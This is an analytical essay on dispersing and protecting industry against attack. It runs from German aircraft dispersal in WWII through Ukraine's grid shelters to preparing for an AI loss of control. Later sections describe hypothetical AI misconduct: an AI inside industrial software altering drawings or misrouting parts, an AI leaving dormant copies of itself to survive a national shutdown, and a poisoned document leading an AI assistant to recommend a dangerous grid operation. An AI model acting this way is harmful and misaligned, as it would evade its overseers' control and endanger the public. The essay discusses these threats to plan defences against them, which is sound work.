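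Saur planned to split 27 main plants among 729 small ones. The industry probably never reached that number. Gallant writes that it did, but the *Aircraft Division Industry Report*, whose investigators had Saur's own account, gives about 300 at the end of the war. Horace Gilbert (1946), in *The Air Offensive Against Germany*, counts 329 sites for March and April 1944 alone.

Companies had to find their own premises, such as textile mills and tram depots. The authorities ordered the workers to move with their machines. Before moving, many plants ran extra shifts to build up a stock of parts, which lengthened *C*, the time their customers could wait. Moving was also easier because most of the jigs, the frames that hold parts in position during assembly, bolted together and did not have to stay fixed to one floor.

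The system's most useful feature was that several companies built the same aircraft. In May 1944 bombers hit the plant in Posen that supplied all of Focke-Wulf's tail assemblies. Arado and Fieseler made the same fighter under licence, so officials could send tails from those two companies' reserves to Focke-Wulf while the work at Posen moved to scattered sites.

Other industries could not disperse this way. Germany made its aviation fuel in a few huge synthetic oil plants, and had not finished splitting them up or moving them underground when the war ended. The biggest, at Leuna, was attacked 22 times. Repair crews repeatedly got it running again within days or weeks, but from the first raid to the end of the war its output averaged 9% of capacity.

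### What dispersal cost

The engine and aircraft company Junkers put the cost of dispersing its operations at about 50 million Reichsmarks. Moving engine production into tunnels at Nordhausen set it back by three months.

Most of the problems continued after the move. Three hundred sites need far more managers, inspectors and drivers than 27. One German official, Frydag, estimated that dispersal required 20% more workers. Gallant gives higher figures, with efficiency down 20–25% and a workforce up to 50% larger. Design changes became almost impossible to introduce efficiently, because every site making the part had to change at the same time. Toolmakers were also in short supply, because each new site needed its own set of jigs.

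Quality suffered too. To make parts that fitted each other, the sites had to check their jigs regularly against master copies, which became harder to send around as transport got worse. Inspectors had to travel between factories instead of staying in one. After the war Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained that components from different sources were no longer properly interchangeable. Besides dispersal, Gallant blames untrained workers and sabotage by prisoners whom the companies used as slave labour.

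The *Aircraft Division Industry Report* tries to put a number on all this. It estimates that bombing cost Germany about 18,000 aircraft between July 1943 and December 1944, when reported production was 53,000. About half of that loss came from direct damage and half from dispersal and the inefficiency that followed. On those figures, dispersal cost about 13% of what the industry could have made:

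9,000 / (53,000 + 18,000) ≈ 0.13

According to the same report, the loss would probably have been as large or larger without dispersal. This is at best a cautious endorsement, and it depends on an estimate of what undamaged factories would have produced.

### Why output rose anyway

German fighter production rose after the raids. The German air force accepted 1,016 single-engine fighters in February 1944, 2,177 in June and 3,031 in September, according to *The Strategic Bomber Strikes Ahead*, a chapter of the official history of the US Army Air Forces. The chapter calls dispersal "highly successful" until late 1944, though perhaps wasteful in the end.

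Dispersal can't explain the start of the rise. Gilbert reports that production of single-engine fighters grew by 30% in March, when many plants had barely begun to move. Spare capacity explains that month better. Before 1944 most aircraft plants worked a single shift, so half of them could in theory have made the same number of aircraft by working two shifts. The plants Germany had in 1941 could probably have produced the record output of 1944 if nobody had bombed them.

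Using the spare capacity took labour. The Fighter Staff raised the working week to 72 hours, gave extra rations for long shifts and threatened managers with arrest. Germany also had millions of foreign workers, many of them forced, and without them it would have struggled to spare people for repairs. The Air & Space Forces Association's *The USSBS' Eye on Europe* (2011) cites the Survey's figure of 2.5 million workers employed in clearing debris, rebuilding, dispersing plants and making other repairs.

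Some historians give less credit to emergency measures of any kind. Budraß, Scherner and Streb, whose work Gallant uses, attribute the growth in the industry's output to learning, outsourcing and fixed-price contracts, all of which began well before the raids. Preparations for the 1944 surge had also begun six to nine months earlier. The surge looks smaller when measured by weight than by number of aircraft, because the factories were making more small fighters and fewer bombers.

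The Allies also gave the aircraft plants time to recover by turning most of their bombers in the spring against French railways and then German oil. Some of the fighters may never have existed. The Army Air Forces history mentions 26,000 that nobody can account for, and suggests that officials may have invented them to reassure their superiors.

No one can separate these causes exactly. Most likely, spare machines and extra labour made the increase possible, and dispersal kept later raids from undoing it. A modern factory that already runs day and night would lose production by dispersing and couldn't add a second shift to make up for it.

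### When the railways failed

Dispersed plants depend on transport much more than concentrated ones. In a single large factory, a finished wing goes to the assembly hall on a trolley. After dispersal it might travel several hundred miles by rail, and so might the parts for the next stage. Lorries carried less than 3% of German commercial freight, so they could not replace the railways.

In September and October 1944 the Allies began much heavier attacks on railway yards, bridges, lines and trains. The number of goods wagons loaded in Germany fell from about 900,000 in the week ending 19 August to 550,000 in the week ending 23 December, and to 214,000 in the week ending 3 March 1945. Bombing also closed the main canals between the Ruhr and the rest of northern Germany.

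Aircraft parts were among the first goods to get stuck. A full train of coal can run straight from the mine to a power station, but a few wagons of tail assemblies have to go through a marshalling yard, where workers sort them into trains for different destinations. The yards were a main target, so the attack did the most harm to the kind of traffic that dispersed factories create.

The US Strategic Bombing Survey calls the attack on transport the decisive blow to the German economy. Gilbert, who worked on its aircraft study, rates the attack as less effective. He points out that repair gangs could clear a rail yard quickly, and that in December 1944 the German army sent more than a thousand trains through some of the worst-bombed yards for its Ardennes offensive. Both can be right, because Germany gave military trains priority and kept them moving by cutting other traffic, including shipments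 of parts its factories needed.

Aircraft production declined only gradually after September, more slowly than traffic. The air force still accepted 3,155 planes of all types in December, probably because assembly plants had parts in stock. In January, a lack of fuel stopped production of almost everything except jets. The transport collapse would very likely have stopped it soon afterwards anyway.

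The Daimler-Benz works at Neckar-Els, for example, made crankshafts and other engine parts in a gypsum mine near Heidelberg and sent them to an assembly plant south of Berlin. On 23 March 1945 bombers attacked a nearby railway bridge. The raid did no serious damage to the mine, but it hit the power cables, water supply, access road and railway. The managers concluded that an underground plant was hopeless unless it had its own power, water, forge and foundry and did its own assembly, which meant reversing the dispersal.

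### Japan's late start

Japan dispersed its industry later than Germany and under worse conditions. The US Strategic Bombing Survey found that the military's aircraft depots started moving in August 1944. Most of the private companies waited until American bombers began attacking them that November, and were still moving machines the next spring.

By July 1945 Japanese aircraft production was less than half its September 1944 peak. Bombing, dispersal and the American blockade all contributed. The blockade had cut off raw materials before the first factory moved, so Japan had much less slack than Germany. Its plants lost production during the move, and there was seldom a second factory with spare parts to make up the loss.

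Small sites were not always safer either. Many of Tokyo's suppliers were workshops in crowded wooden neighbourhoods, and the fire raid of 9–10 March 1945 burned about 16 square miles of the city. Dispersal protects workshops when an attacker has to pick targets one by one, but does little when the attacker can destroy the whole district.

### The arithmetic of ten sites

The German and Japanese cases suggest that the number of sites matters less than how they depend on each other. Suppose a country splits a factory among ten sites, each with a 0.7 chance of surviving an attack, independently of the others.

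If the sites are interchangeable and the country can manage with any five, the probability that it has enough is

*P* = Σ C(10, *k*) × 0.7ᵏ × 0.3¹⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.95

where the sum runs from *k* = 5 to *k* = 10, and C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* sites out of ten. If each site instead does one step of the work, so that production needs all ten, the probability is

0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03

If there is also a 0.2 chance of a common-cause failure that stops every site, both results fall by a fifth, to about 0.76 and 0.02. The table also includes a single large plant with the same 0.7 chance of survival, and two versions of the ten-step chain with duplicate sites for every step.

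| Arrangement | Independent losses only | With a 0.2 chance of common-cause failure |
|---|---|---|
| One large plant | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Ten interchangeable sites, five needed | 0.95 | 0.76 |
| Ten steps, one site each | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Ten steps, two sites each | 0.39 | 0.31 |
| Ten steps, three sites each | 0.76 | 0.61 |

Splitting a factory into ten steps at ten sites is far worse than leaving it in one place. Having two sites for every step, which was roughly German practice, is still worse. It takes 30 sites to do slightly better than the single plant.

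Dispersal also doesn't increase the average amount of production that survives. If each site has a 70% chance of surviving, an average of seven out of ten small sites survive, which preserves the same output on average as one big site of the same total capacity. Dispersal replaces a 30% chance of losing everything with a near certainty of losing something, which is worthwhile only if the country can manage with reduced output.

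The model leaves out repairs, stocks, and the roads, railways and communications between sites. It treats a damaged site as lost for good, although Leuna was partly working again about ten days after its first raid. Stocks kept German assembly lines going for months after the railways began to fail. If transport has a 0.5 chance of holding up, the 0.95 for interchangeable sites stays about the same when each site makes a complete product from local supplies, but falls by about half when they all need deliveries.

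The 0.7 is also unlikely to stay fixed. A small workshop may be harder to find than a large factory, which raises its chance of survival, but it may have weaker walls and no air defences. An intelligent attacker would look for the step with the fewest sites rather than choose targets at random.

### Ukraine's workshops

Ukraine's drone industry is the closest modern equivalent of German dispersal. The government says hundreds of companies made more than 2.2 million drones in 2024. Many worked in small premises. Fire Point, which makes long-range drones and cruise missiles, says it spreads its work over dozens of secret sites.

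By contrast, Russian missiles hit a large factory near Kyiv before it had opened. The Turkish company Baykar was building it to make its Bayraktar drones, and the strike in August 2025 was reportedly the fourth in about six months.

This is fairly good evidence that dispersal works against long-range strikes, but not proof. Ukraine does not publish a list of the workshops it has lost, since that would help Russia aim, so outsiders can't calculate a survival rate. Output also grew because of new orders, new companies and foreign money, just as German output grew for reasons unrelated to dispersal. Ukraine's air defences also shot down many weapons that might have hit their targets.

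The workshops are also less independent than they look. Most do the final assembly of small drones, and many buy their motors, batteries, cameras and magnets from China, which has tightened its export controls on drone parts since 2023. Suppose ten workshops have a 0.95 chance of making enough drones between them, but all need motors from one supplier with a 0.7 chance of continuing to deliver. The combined chance is

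0.95 × 0.7 ≈ 0.67

That is lower than the 0.7 for a single plant with a secure supply of motors. Adding more workshops would barely improve it, but adding a second, independent motor supplier would raise it to about 0.87. Some Ukrainian firms have started making their own motors and flight controllers, though these often contain imported magnets or chips.

### One supplier or one network

Ordinary companies have the same weakness. In February 1997 a fire destroyed a factory belonging to Aisin, which made nearly all the brake valves for Toyota's cars. Toyota kept very small stocks, so almost all its Japanese assembly lines stopped within days. Aisin sent its drawings to anyone who could help. More than 60 firms, including a sewing-machine manufacturer, began making valves, and Toyota was close to normal production in about a week. Production could be dispersed this quickly because the valves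 were simple enough to make with general-purpose machine tools, which is not true of advanced chips.

In March 2022 Toyota stopped all 14 of its Japanese assembly plants for a day after a cyberattack on Kojima, a supplier of plastic parts. The plants and their own computers were intact, but Toyota couldn't order parts from Kojima in the normal way.

A much longer stoppage followed at the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover. Intruders got into the company's computer network at the end of August 2025, and it shut down its systems to contain them. Production stopped at its British factories and at plants abroad, including those in Slovakia and India. The company began restarting in stages on 8 October, about five weeks later. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that assesses such events, estimated that the incident cost the British economy £1.9 billion and affected more than 5,000 organisations.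 Many were suppliers whose own computers were unaffected.

The attackers were people, and there is no evidence that an AI system acted by itself. But the attack caused a common-cause failure in manufacturing. The factories were far enough apart that a bombing raid on one would have spared the others, yet they shared the systems that handled orders, parts and deliveries. By comparison, the heaviest raids on German aircraft plants in February 1944 did not stop fighter production for even a month.

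It was still one company, and other carmakers kept producing because they used separate networks and different suppliers for many parts. In an attack on industry as a whole, that kind of separation would matter more than the distance between buildings.

### Coordinating without a network

Scattered factories have to exchange production numbers, delivery addresses and design changes, and today they do most of this through shared software. An AI system inside that software could read the address of every site, send parts to the wrong place or change a dimension in a drawing by half a millimetre. The altered drawing might be the worst of these, because nobody would notice until the parts failed to fit.

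Encryption solves some of this, because even a very capable system probably couldn't read a properly encrypted message. But the system could read the message on an infected computer at either end, and it could learn which sites work together from the pattern of traffic alone.

Cutting the sites off from outside networks would be safer but slower. Couriers could carry designs and schedules on paper or on drives. If each courier made ten stops a day, 30 couriers could visit 300 sites daily. Daily visits are fast enough for production schedules and most design changes, but too slow to stop a faulty batch within the hour.

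Drives can carry malicious software as well as drawings. The Stuxnet worm, discovered around 2010, could spread on USB drives and had damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant with no internet connection. Paper avoids that risk, but a modern machine tool needs thousands of lines of instructions, too many to type in reliably from a printout. The sites would need an uncompromised way to check that each file came unaltered from the designers.

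For routine orders, the sites may not need to exchange much information. Toyota developed a method in which each box of parts carries a card. When the assembly line empties the box, the card goes back to the supplier as an order for exactly one more boxful, so the system can run without a computer. This works well when demand is steady and deliveries are reliable, but badly when the design changes every few weeks, as it does for Ukrainian drones when Russia finds a new way to jam them.

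So dispersed sites could probably keep making simple, stable products such as shells without networks. For anything complicated, managers would face the same problem the Germans did, with too few experienced people to put one at every site and no quick way to ask them for help.

### Staying hidden

Concealment protected German factories better than almost any other measure. Late in the war Messerschmitt built more than a dozen wooden factories in forests. The one at Horgau, near Augsburg, had 21 green-roofed buildings under the trees, where 845 people made wings, noses and tails for the Me 262 jet fighter. Another, at Gauting, took two months to build and cost 700,000 Reichsmarks. A smaller underground plant at Kematen cost almost six times as much and was still unfinished after ten months. The Allies never found the exact location of any forest factory.

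Allied intelligence also lost track of the industry as a whole. It estimated that Germany would produce 22,440 aircraft in 1944, but the records show 39,807.

Hiding the sites would be harder now. Commercial satellites can photograph objects about 30 centimetres across, and radar satellites can image the ground at night and through cloud. Other data can reveal what is under a roof. In 2018 an online map of runners' routes, collected from fitness trackers, showed the outlines of military bases. An AI system with access to electricity meters, phone locations, delivery records and company accounts could search them all together far faster than human analysts could.

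Even so, finding a small workshop among thousands of ordinary ones is difficult. Imagine 300 arms workshops in a country with 100,000 other small workshops. An AI system correctly flags 90% of the arms workshops and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It ends up with 270 real targets and 1,000 false ones, so only about a fifth of its list is correct:

270 / (270 + 1,000) ≈ 0.21

An attacker with a few hundred missiles would waste most of them on false targets. But if better data cut the false alarm rate to 0.1%, only 100 false targets would remain, and almost three quarters of the list would be real workshops. The workshops' safety depends on how ordinary they look in the records. A basement full of soldering irons looks more ordinary than a hall that draws several megawatts, and a transformer factory or a chip fab could not be hidden at all.

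Deliveries are the hardest thing to disguise. Messerschmitt used stretches of motorway near its forest factories as runways. Allied photo interpreters missed the factories but noticed the runways, and fighters destroyed many of the new jets standing half hidden beside the road.

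## Preparing industry before an attack

The Soviet and German governments relocated and dispersed their industry during a war. Cold War planners assumed they would not have time to do this once a war began. A Soviet bomber needed hours to reach the United States, but from about 1960 a missile could reach it in half an hour. Only measures finished in peacetime could protect a factory from a missile, and the same is true of sabotage through software.

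### The American ten-mile rule

In August 1951 President Truman announced a policy of dispersing American industry. Companies could leave existing plants where they were, but the government asked them to build new ones at least ten miles from likely targets, such as city centres and dense factory districts. It could not order them to do this, so it offered tax relief, defence contracts and scarce materials to those that did. Politicians from the industrial north suspected a scheme to move factories to the south. To reassure them, Truman promised that plants could disperse without leaving their region.

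Officials chose ten miles with atomic bombs in mind. The distance at which a bomb wrecks ordinary brick buildings grows with the cube root of its power. For a 20-kiloton bomb, about the size of the one dropped on Nagasaki, it is around 1.2 miles. In March 1954 the United States tested a 15-megaton hydrogen bomb, 750 times as powerful, for which the distance is

1.2 × ∛750 ≈ 11 miles

So the rule was generous when Truman announced it but inadequate less than three years later. The policy faded over the rest of the decade. Its incentives were weak, and companies wanted to stay near their workers and suppliers. Many factories moved to the suburbs in those years, but cheaper land and new motorways also drew them there, so it is hard to tell how many moved because of the bomb.

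### China's Third Front

China went much further. In 1964 Mao Zedong, worried about the American war in Vietnam and the quarrel with the Soviet Union, ordered a new industrial base, known as the Third Front, in the mountains of the interior. By 1980 the state had spent roughly 200 billion yuan on it, around 40% of its capital investment in that period, and had sent some four million people to build and run about 1,100 large and medium-sized projects.

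Although China had years to move existing factories, it built most of these plants new. Between 1964 and 1971 the government also relocated about 380 enterprises, with around 38,000 machines, from the coast and other exposed areas. The Stalin car works alone sent about a third as many pieces of equipment out of Moscow in 1941.

Planners wanted sites near mountains, far apart and if possible in caves. The lorry works at Shiyan spread its workshops along a string of valleys, so parts that would normally cross a factory yard had to travel long distances. Heavy industry took years to start producing. The Panzhihua steelworks, begun in 1965, first made iron in 1970.

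The economist Barry Naughton estimated in 1988 that the Third Front had left Chinese industrial output 10–15% lower than it would otherwise have been. Jingting Fan and Ben Zou later found that places that received the plants were still more industrial decades afterwards than similar places that did not. Both findings can be true, because a factory can help a poor valley and still be a bad investment for the country. Nobody attacked China, so there is no evidence of how well the plants would have survived. From the 1980s the government moved many of the plants in the worst locations back to cities.

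### Burying the machines

In the 1970s, Americans argued about whether the Soviet Union could protect its factories without moving them. Engineers at Boeing, led by Thomas K. Jones, packed machine tools in soft material, covered them with earth and set off large explosions nearby. The tools survived blasts that would have flattened a factory building. Jones told a congressional committee in 1976 that Soviet industry could use such methods to recover from a nuclear war within a few years.

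The CIA reported in 1978 that it had found little sign of the Soviets doing this on a large scale, and that they were still building new plants next to old ones. Other critics pointed out that an attacker could use more warheads or explode them closer to the ground. In 1979 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, calculated that ten American missiles could destroy 73% of Soviet oil refining. A refinery cannot be protected by piling earth over it, and machine tools are not much use without fuel.

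Boeing's demonstration that a machine could survive was probably sound, but so were the critics' doubts that an economy could. Burying a factory's machines takes days, so even this method needs some warning, and it would not protect against an attack through software.

### What today's measures protect against

Most of the measures in the table help much more in some of the three test cases than in others. The costs and times are rough estimates, except where the text below gives a source or an example.

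| Measure | Advancing force | Long-range strike | Simultaneous sabotage | Cost | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate plant in another region | Helps if the attacker stops short of it | Helps | Helps only with separate software | Up to $20 billion or more for an advanced fab | Four to five years for a fab |
| Spare transformers and parts | Little help | Helps | Helps if equipment is damaged | Around $10 million for a very large transformer | Years to buy, days or weeks to install |
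| Stocks of chips and components | Buys time | Buys time | Buys time | Perhaps 10% of their value a year | Months |
| Physical shelters | No help | Helps against drones and fragments | No help | About $1.5 million each in one Ukrainian programme | Months to years |
| Local generators and batteries | Little help | Helps | Helps if their controls are isolated | About $0.7 million per MW for batteries in Ukraine | Months to two years |
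| Isolated controls and manual operation | No help | Little help | Helps | Mostly staff and training | Weeks to a year |
| Varied software and equipment | No help | No help | Limits the spread | Extra engineering and spares | Years, as equipment wears out |

Building duplicate plants is the slowest preparation. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC announced its first advanced fab in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. At first it had to send finished wafers back to Taiwan for packaging, so the new fab duplicated only part of the process.

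Spare equipment can be installed quickly if it has already been bought. In 2012 an American government project moved three emergency transformers by road from St Louis to Houston and had them running in less than a week. The designers had split the usual large unit into three smaller ones that could travel on ordinary heavy trailers.

Stockpiles can keep factories running for a while when supplies are short. After the 2011 earthquake, Toyota had its suppliers hold two to six months' worth of chips, depending on how long replacements took. When a worldwide shortage began in late 2020, Toyota kept producing while other carmakers closed plants. By September 2021 the shortage had outlasted the stocks, and Toyota cut its planned production for the month by 40%.

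### Shelters on Ukraine's power grid

Ukraine's power grid is the largest modern test of protecting equipment in place. Ukraine's energy ministry counted 4,500 Russian attacks on the energy system in 2025, using 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones, according to the International Energy Agency's 2026 study *Energy System Resilience*. In mid-January 2026 the country needed 18 GW of electricity but could supply only about 11 GW, and some areas had no power for at least 17 hours a day. Protection did not prevent a severe crisis, though the system kept working.

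Ukraine's second-level shelters protect against attack drones and debris, and its third-level shelters protect against missiles. The state reconstruction agency had finished the main work on second-level protection at 110 sites by July 2026 but had signed no contracts for third-level shelters in 2025 or 2026, according to Telegraf's *Защиты энергетики от ракет не будет* (2026).

Officials say the shelters work. In 2023 Denys Shmyhal, then prime minister, claimed that sandbags, nets and concrete blocks had been effective "80 to 90 percent of the time", according to Sheremet's *Concrete blocks and sandbags*. But he was talking especially about falling debris and off-course drones, which are the easiest to stop. In November 2026, as energy minister, he said that a ballistic missile had hit only one of 235 second-level shelters in six months, according to UA.News' *W ciągu pół roku odnotowano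 tylko jeden przypadek trafienia obiektu energetycznego chronionego*.

One hit in six months may only mean that Russia was aiming at something else. Serhii Nahorniak, a member of parliament's energy committee, says in Texty.org.ua's *Лише третина трансформаторів у саркофагах* (2026) that Russian drones avoid the concrete shelters and target transformers protected only by sand-filled baskets. Ivan Yuryk, a board member of the grid operator Ukrenergo, describes a similar change in DSnews.ua's *Росія змінила тактику ударів по електропідстанціях* (2026). He says the largest transformers are now fairly well protected, so Russia uses cluster warheads to spread damage across the switches, relays and measuring equipment in the open yard.

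This still helps the defenders, since a switch is much easier to replace than a large transformer. But a substation can't deliver electricity without working switches, even if its transformer is intact, and Yuryk says that repairs after these attacks take a very long time. Ukrenergo also can't enclose a whole substation, because some parts have to stay uncovered for technical reasons, according to Novyny.LIVE's *Россия усилила удары по энергетике Украины* (2026).

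Nahorniak and the ministry disagree about how much of the power grid Ukraine has protected. Nahorniak says that only a third of Ukrenergo's transformers have concrete shelters and only three of its 84 substations have underground buildings for their relays. According to UA.News' *Ukraine has begun strengthening security at 170 Ukrenergo substations*, work was complete at nearly 120 of 170 sites in October 2026. The difference may come from counting sand-filled baskets as protection and counting several sites at one substation. Each side also has a motive for its account, since Nahorniak blames the ministry for the delays and the ministry wants to show progress.

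The authorities in Kyiv region planned 26 shelters to protect energy facilities but had not finished one by November 2026, according to *Мільярди освоїли, а захист не побудували* (Дуніна, 2026). The programme's 1.8 billion hryvnias come to about $1.5 million for each planned shelter. The head of the region said that the shelters were 40% ready in mid-July and that work then slowed, according to Ukrinform's *Калашник прокоментував ситуацію із будівництвом захисту енергетики на Київщині* (2026). Ukraine built this slowly even after more than four years under attack, so a country at peace should not count on building shelters quickly once it feels threatened.

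### Spares and local power in Ukraine

Yuryk says crews can repair much of the damage from missiles and drones in two or three hours if Russia does not strike again. He attributes some of that speed to the emergency stock that Ukrenergo has built up, partly with more than €1 billion from foreign donors. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian energy think tank, argues that standard repair kits and mobile substations did more to speed up repairs than the amount of money available. It says they can cut repairs from weeks to days. These are judgements by people close to the system, without a controlled comparison, but they are plausible because a crew without the right part has to wait for it, however much money it has.

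Power stations are different because structures as large as a boiler house are not kept as spares. In two years, Ukraine restored only about 5 GW of the more than 25 GW of generating capacity it had lost, according to EUISS, the European Union's institute for security studies.

Local generation is meant to avoid both problems. A small solar field with no grid connection has kept drinking water running in a suburb of Mykolaiv since 2025, according to Hockenos (2026), *In Ukraine, distributed renewables foil Russia's assaults*. On a larger scale, the energy company DTEK spent $140 million on batteries at six secret sites. Together they can deliver 200 MW and could supply about 600,000 homes for two hours, according to Mint's *Ukraine's new strategy for keeping the lights on*.

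That is roughly 400 MWh. A factory that draws a steady 20 MW would use it all in

400 / 20 = 20 hours

Batteries on this scale can supply power during a repair or give a plant time to shut down safely, but they cannot keep heavy industry running through a long outage. Generators can do that as long as fuel keeps arriving.

Progress has been slow here too. Ukraine's renewable capacity grew by about 16% between the start of 2025 and mid-2026, but fewer than half of its medical facilities have solar panels and batteries, and none can run entirely without the grid, even for a few hours. These figures come from UNIAN's *Сонячної та вітрогенерації все більше, але цього мало* (2026), a summary of a *Foreign Policy* article. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of Ukrenergo, says the programme has effectively failed. He still wants more small plants, which he considers far harder to find and destroy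 than the 10 to 15 old power stations Ukraine keeps repairing.

The location of generators matters as much as their number. On 7 November 2026 President Zelensky said Ukraine was producing more electricity than it used but still had serious shortages because Russia had damaged substations and lines, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. A generator beside the factory avoids this problem because its power doesn't have to travel across the country.

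An AI attacker would complicate the case for small generators. The IEA warns that a decentralised grid creates thousands of possible entry points for intruders. Ten thousand batteries are hard to bomb, but if one company's software controls them all, an intruder might be able to stop them all at once.

### Proposals made with AI in mind

Gruetzemacher proposes two kinds of preparation for a loss of control. The first is meant to keep people able to regain control, however capable the AI system becomes. For example, a check built into robots' hardware would stop them from working unless equipment under human control regularly renewed their permission. Large power stations would have physical shutdown switches that no software could override, and restarting a station would take two people. The second kind is meant to help society survive the shutdowns that might be needed to contain an AI system,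 and it includes reserves of food, medicines and power.

Gruetzemacher argues that these measures are politically easier than slowing AI development, and that they might deter an AI system by making the result of an attack less certain. The paper is a conceptual framework, so it offers no tests or cost estimates, and he says it needs much more work before anyone could put it into practice. The permission system for robots could create a new weakness, because a fault in the equipment that issues permissions would stop every robot in the country.

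Dubber and Lazar suggest more modest measures. Operators should divide their networks so that an intruder in a water plant's controls cannot reach the power grid. They should also be able to run equipment by hand, and should keep paper records and recovery instructions that do not depend on a network. Dubber and Lazar admit that security guidance has recommended these measures for years. Operators have often not adopted them, because of the cost or because they trust their existing defences.

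Their paper has no new data on how well such measures work. Better evidence comes from real attacks. After one in 2015, for example, Ukrainian power companies sent crews to work the switches by hand, and after another, Norwegian smelters kept running without most of their computers. Those attackers were people, and they did not also attack the manual fallback.

Even when staff operate equipment manually, an AI attacker might influence what they do. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical grid operator whose engineers use an AI assistant. An attacker alters a document that the assistant relies on, and the assistant recommends a plausible but dangerous switching operation. A tired engineer who is short of time carries it out. Manual operation protects a plant only if the staff have instructions they know nobody has changed and enough practice to notice bad advice.

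### If the duplicates share software

A second plant is usually a copy of the first, because copying is cheaper and safer than designing a new one. Under Intel's "Copy Exactly!" policy, new fabs reproduce the equipment and settings of the original as closely as possible. This helps them produce good chips sooner, but it also means that an attack that works on one fab will probably work on the others. In the earlier example of ten sites, a 0.2 chance of a common-cause failure reduced every arrangement's chance of survival by a fifth, however many copies it had.

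Giving the second plant different software helps less than one would expect, because separately written programs can share faults. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students write 27 separate programs for the same task and ran each on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases much more often than they would have if their faults had been independent, because people tend to make similar mistakes on the difficult parts of a problem. Two manufacturers may also buy the same component or use the same AI model to write their code.

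Variety also conflicts with the best lesson from Ukraine, that standard parts make repairs faster. If every substation is different, attackers and repair crews both have to study each one. A reasonable compromise is to standardise the physical equipment, including its voltages, connections and mountings, and vary the software that controls it. Identical spare transformers don't run software themselves, so they don't share a software flaw that could make them fail together.

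The plants do not always need to run different software. A plant that runs the same software as the others is much safer with its controls disconnected. Its staff can also keep clean copies of the software offline and restore it after an attack. They would have to make some of those copies months apart, in case an intruder was already in the system when they made the latest one.

### If the defenders cut the power

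The responses Gruetzemacher describes become more drastic as the danger grows. At first, officials isolate particular systems. In a more serious case, they shut down data centres and parts of the internet. In the worst case, they stop their own country's industry by shutting down power and production nationwide, and accept catastrophic harm to prevent something worse.

He recognises this, which is why he includes a second kind of preparation. A government that expects a shutdown to kill many people will hesitate to order one. If hospitals, water supplies and essential factories can manage for a few weeks, the government can order the shutdown sooner.

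Nobody knows how long such a shutdown would last. Gruetzemacher points out that an AI system might leave dormant copies of itself on ordinary devices, so officials would want to find them before reconnecting anything. If *S* is the length of the shutdown and *R* the time to restart, a country can do without a plant only if

*S* + *R* ≤ *C*

If the power is off for two weeks, a machine shop that restarts in a day needs 15 days of stock, and a fab that takes 60 days to clean, restart and test needs 74. If the outage lasts six weeks, the machine shop needs 43 days of stock and the fab needs 102.

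A government can limit the damage by cutting the networks first and the power only if that fails, because factories that can run without a network connection would keep producing. It could also give warning, so that staff at aluminium smelters and blast furnaces have time to empty them or make them safe. But a public warning would also alert the AI system.

Local generators would keep factories running while the grid was off, but they could also power a data centre that the AI system was using. Data centres already have backup generators for outages. If a government encourages thousands more private power sources, it needs to know where they are and have a physical way to disconnect them.

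### What to pay for first

An advanced fab costs as much as about 2,000 very large transformers, so a planner with a limited budget has to choose. The list below ranks measures higher if they are cheap, work in more than one test case, or protect things that nobody could replace in time. The planner should in any case compile a register of empty halls with enough power for evacuated machine shops, because it costs so little.

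1. **Isolated controls and manual operation.** This is cheap and takes months at most, and it addresses the kind of attack with the best evidence behind it. It would also help factories to keep working if the government cut the networks. The money should go on clean software copies, printed instructions and regular drills, since a manual control that nobody has practised using may be useless.
2. **Spare transformers and other slow parts.** A country that waits until an attack will wait years for replacements, so it should place these orders at once, even while work on the controls is still going on. It should keep the spares away from the substations they are for. It should also not rely on its neighbours' spares. TEPSA's *Europe's energy security in 2026* (2026) finds that EU rules give no consistent assurance that countries could mobilise equipment and skills during several disruptions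 at once.
3. **Stocks of chips and components.** They help against every kind of attack by lengthening *C*. Chips are small and keep for years in dry storage, so a warehouse can supply a lot of factories. They come after transformers because stocks run out, as Toyota's did.
4. **Shelters for the few most valuable items.** They help only against strikes, and Ukraine's experience suggests that the attacker will move on to whatever is still exposed. It makes sense to protect large transformers and relay rooms and then stop, rather than try to cover whole substations.
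5. **Local power for essential equipment.** Controls, cooling and pumps should come first, so that a plant can shut down without damage. Small factories that make urgent goods should be next. Powering a steelworks or a fab this way would use up the budget.
6. **Varied software.** Replacing working control systems is expensive and can introduce new faults. It is much cheaper to ask for a different supplier when a plant needs new controls anyway, so this should be a rule for purchasing instead of a separate programme.
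7. **Duplicate plants.** They may be the only real protection for advanced chips, but they cost the most and take the longest. A government should pay for one only where a single plant makes something essential with no substitute. It can influence the location of other new plants much more cheaply through tax relief and permits, as Truman tried to do, provided it does not rely on distance alone.
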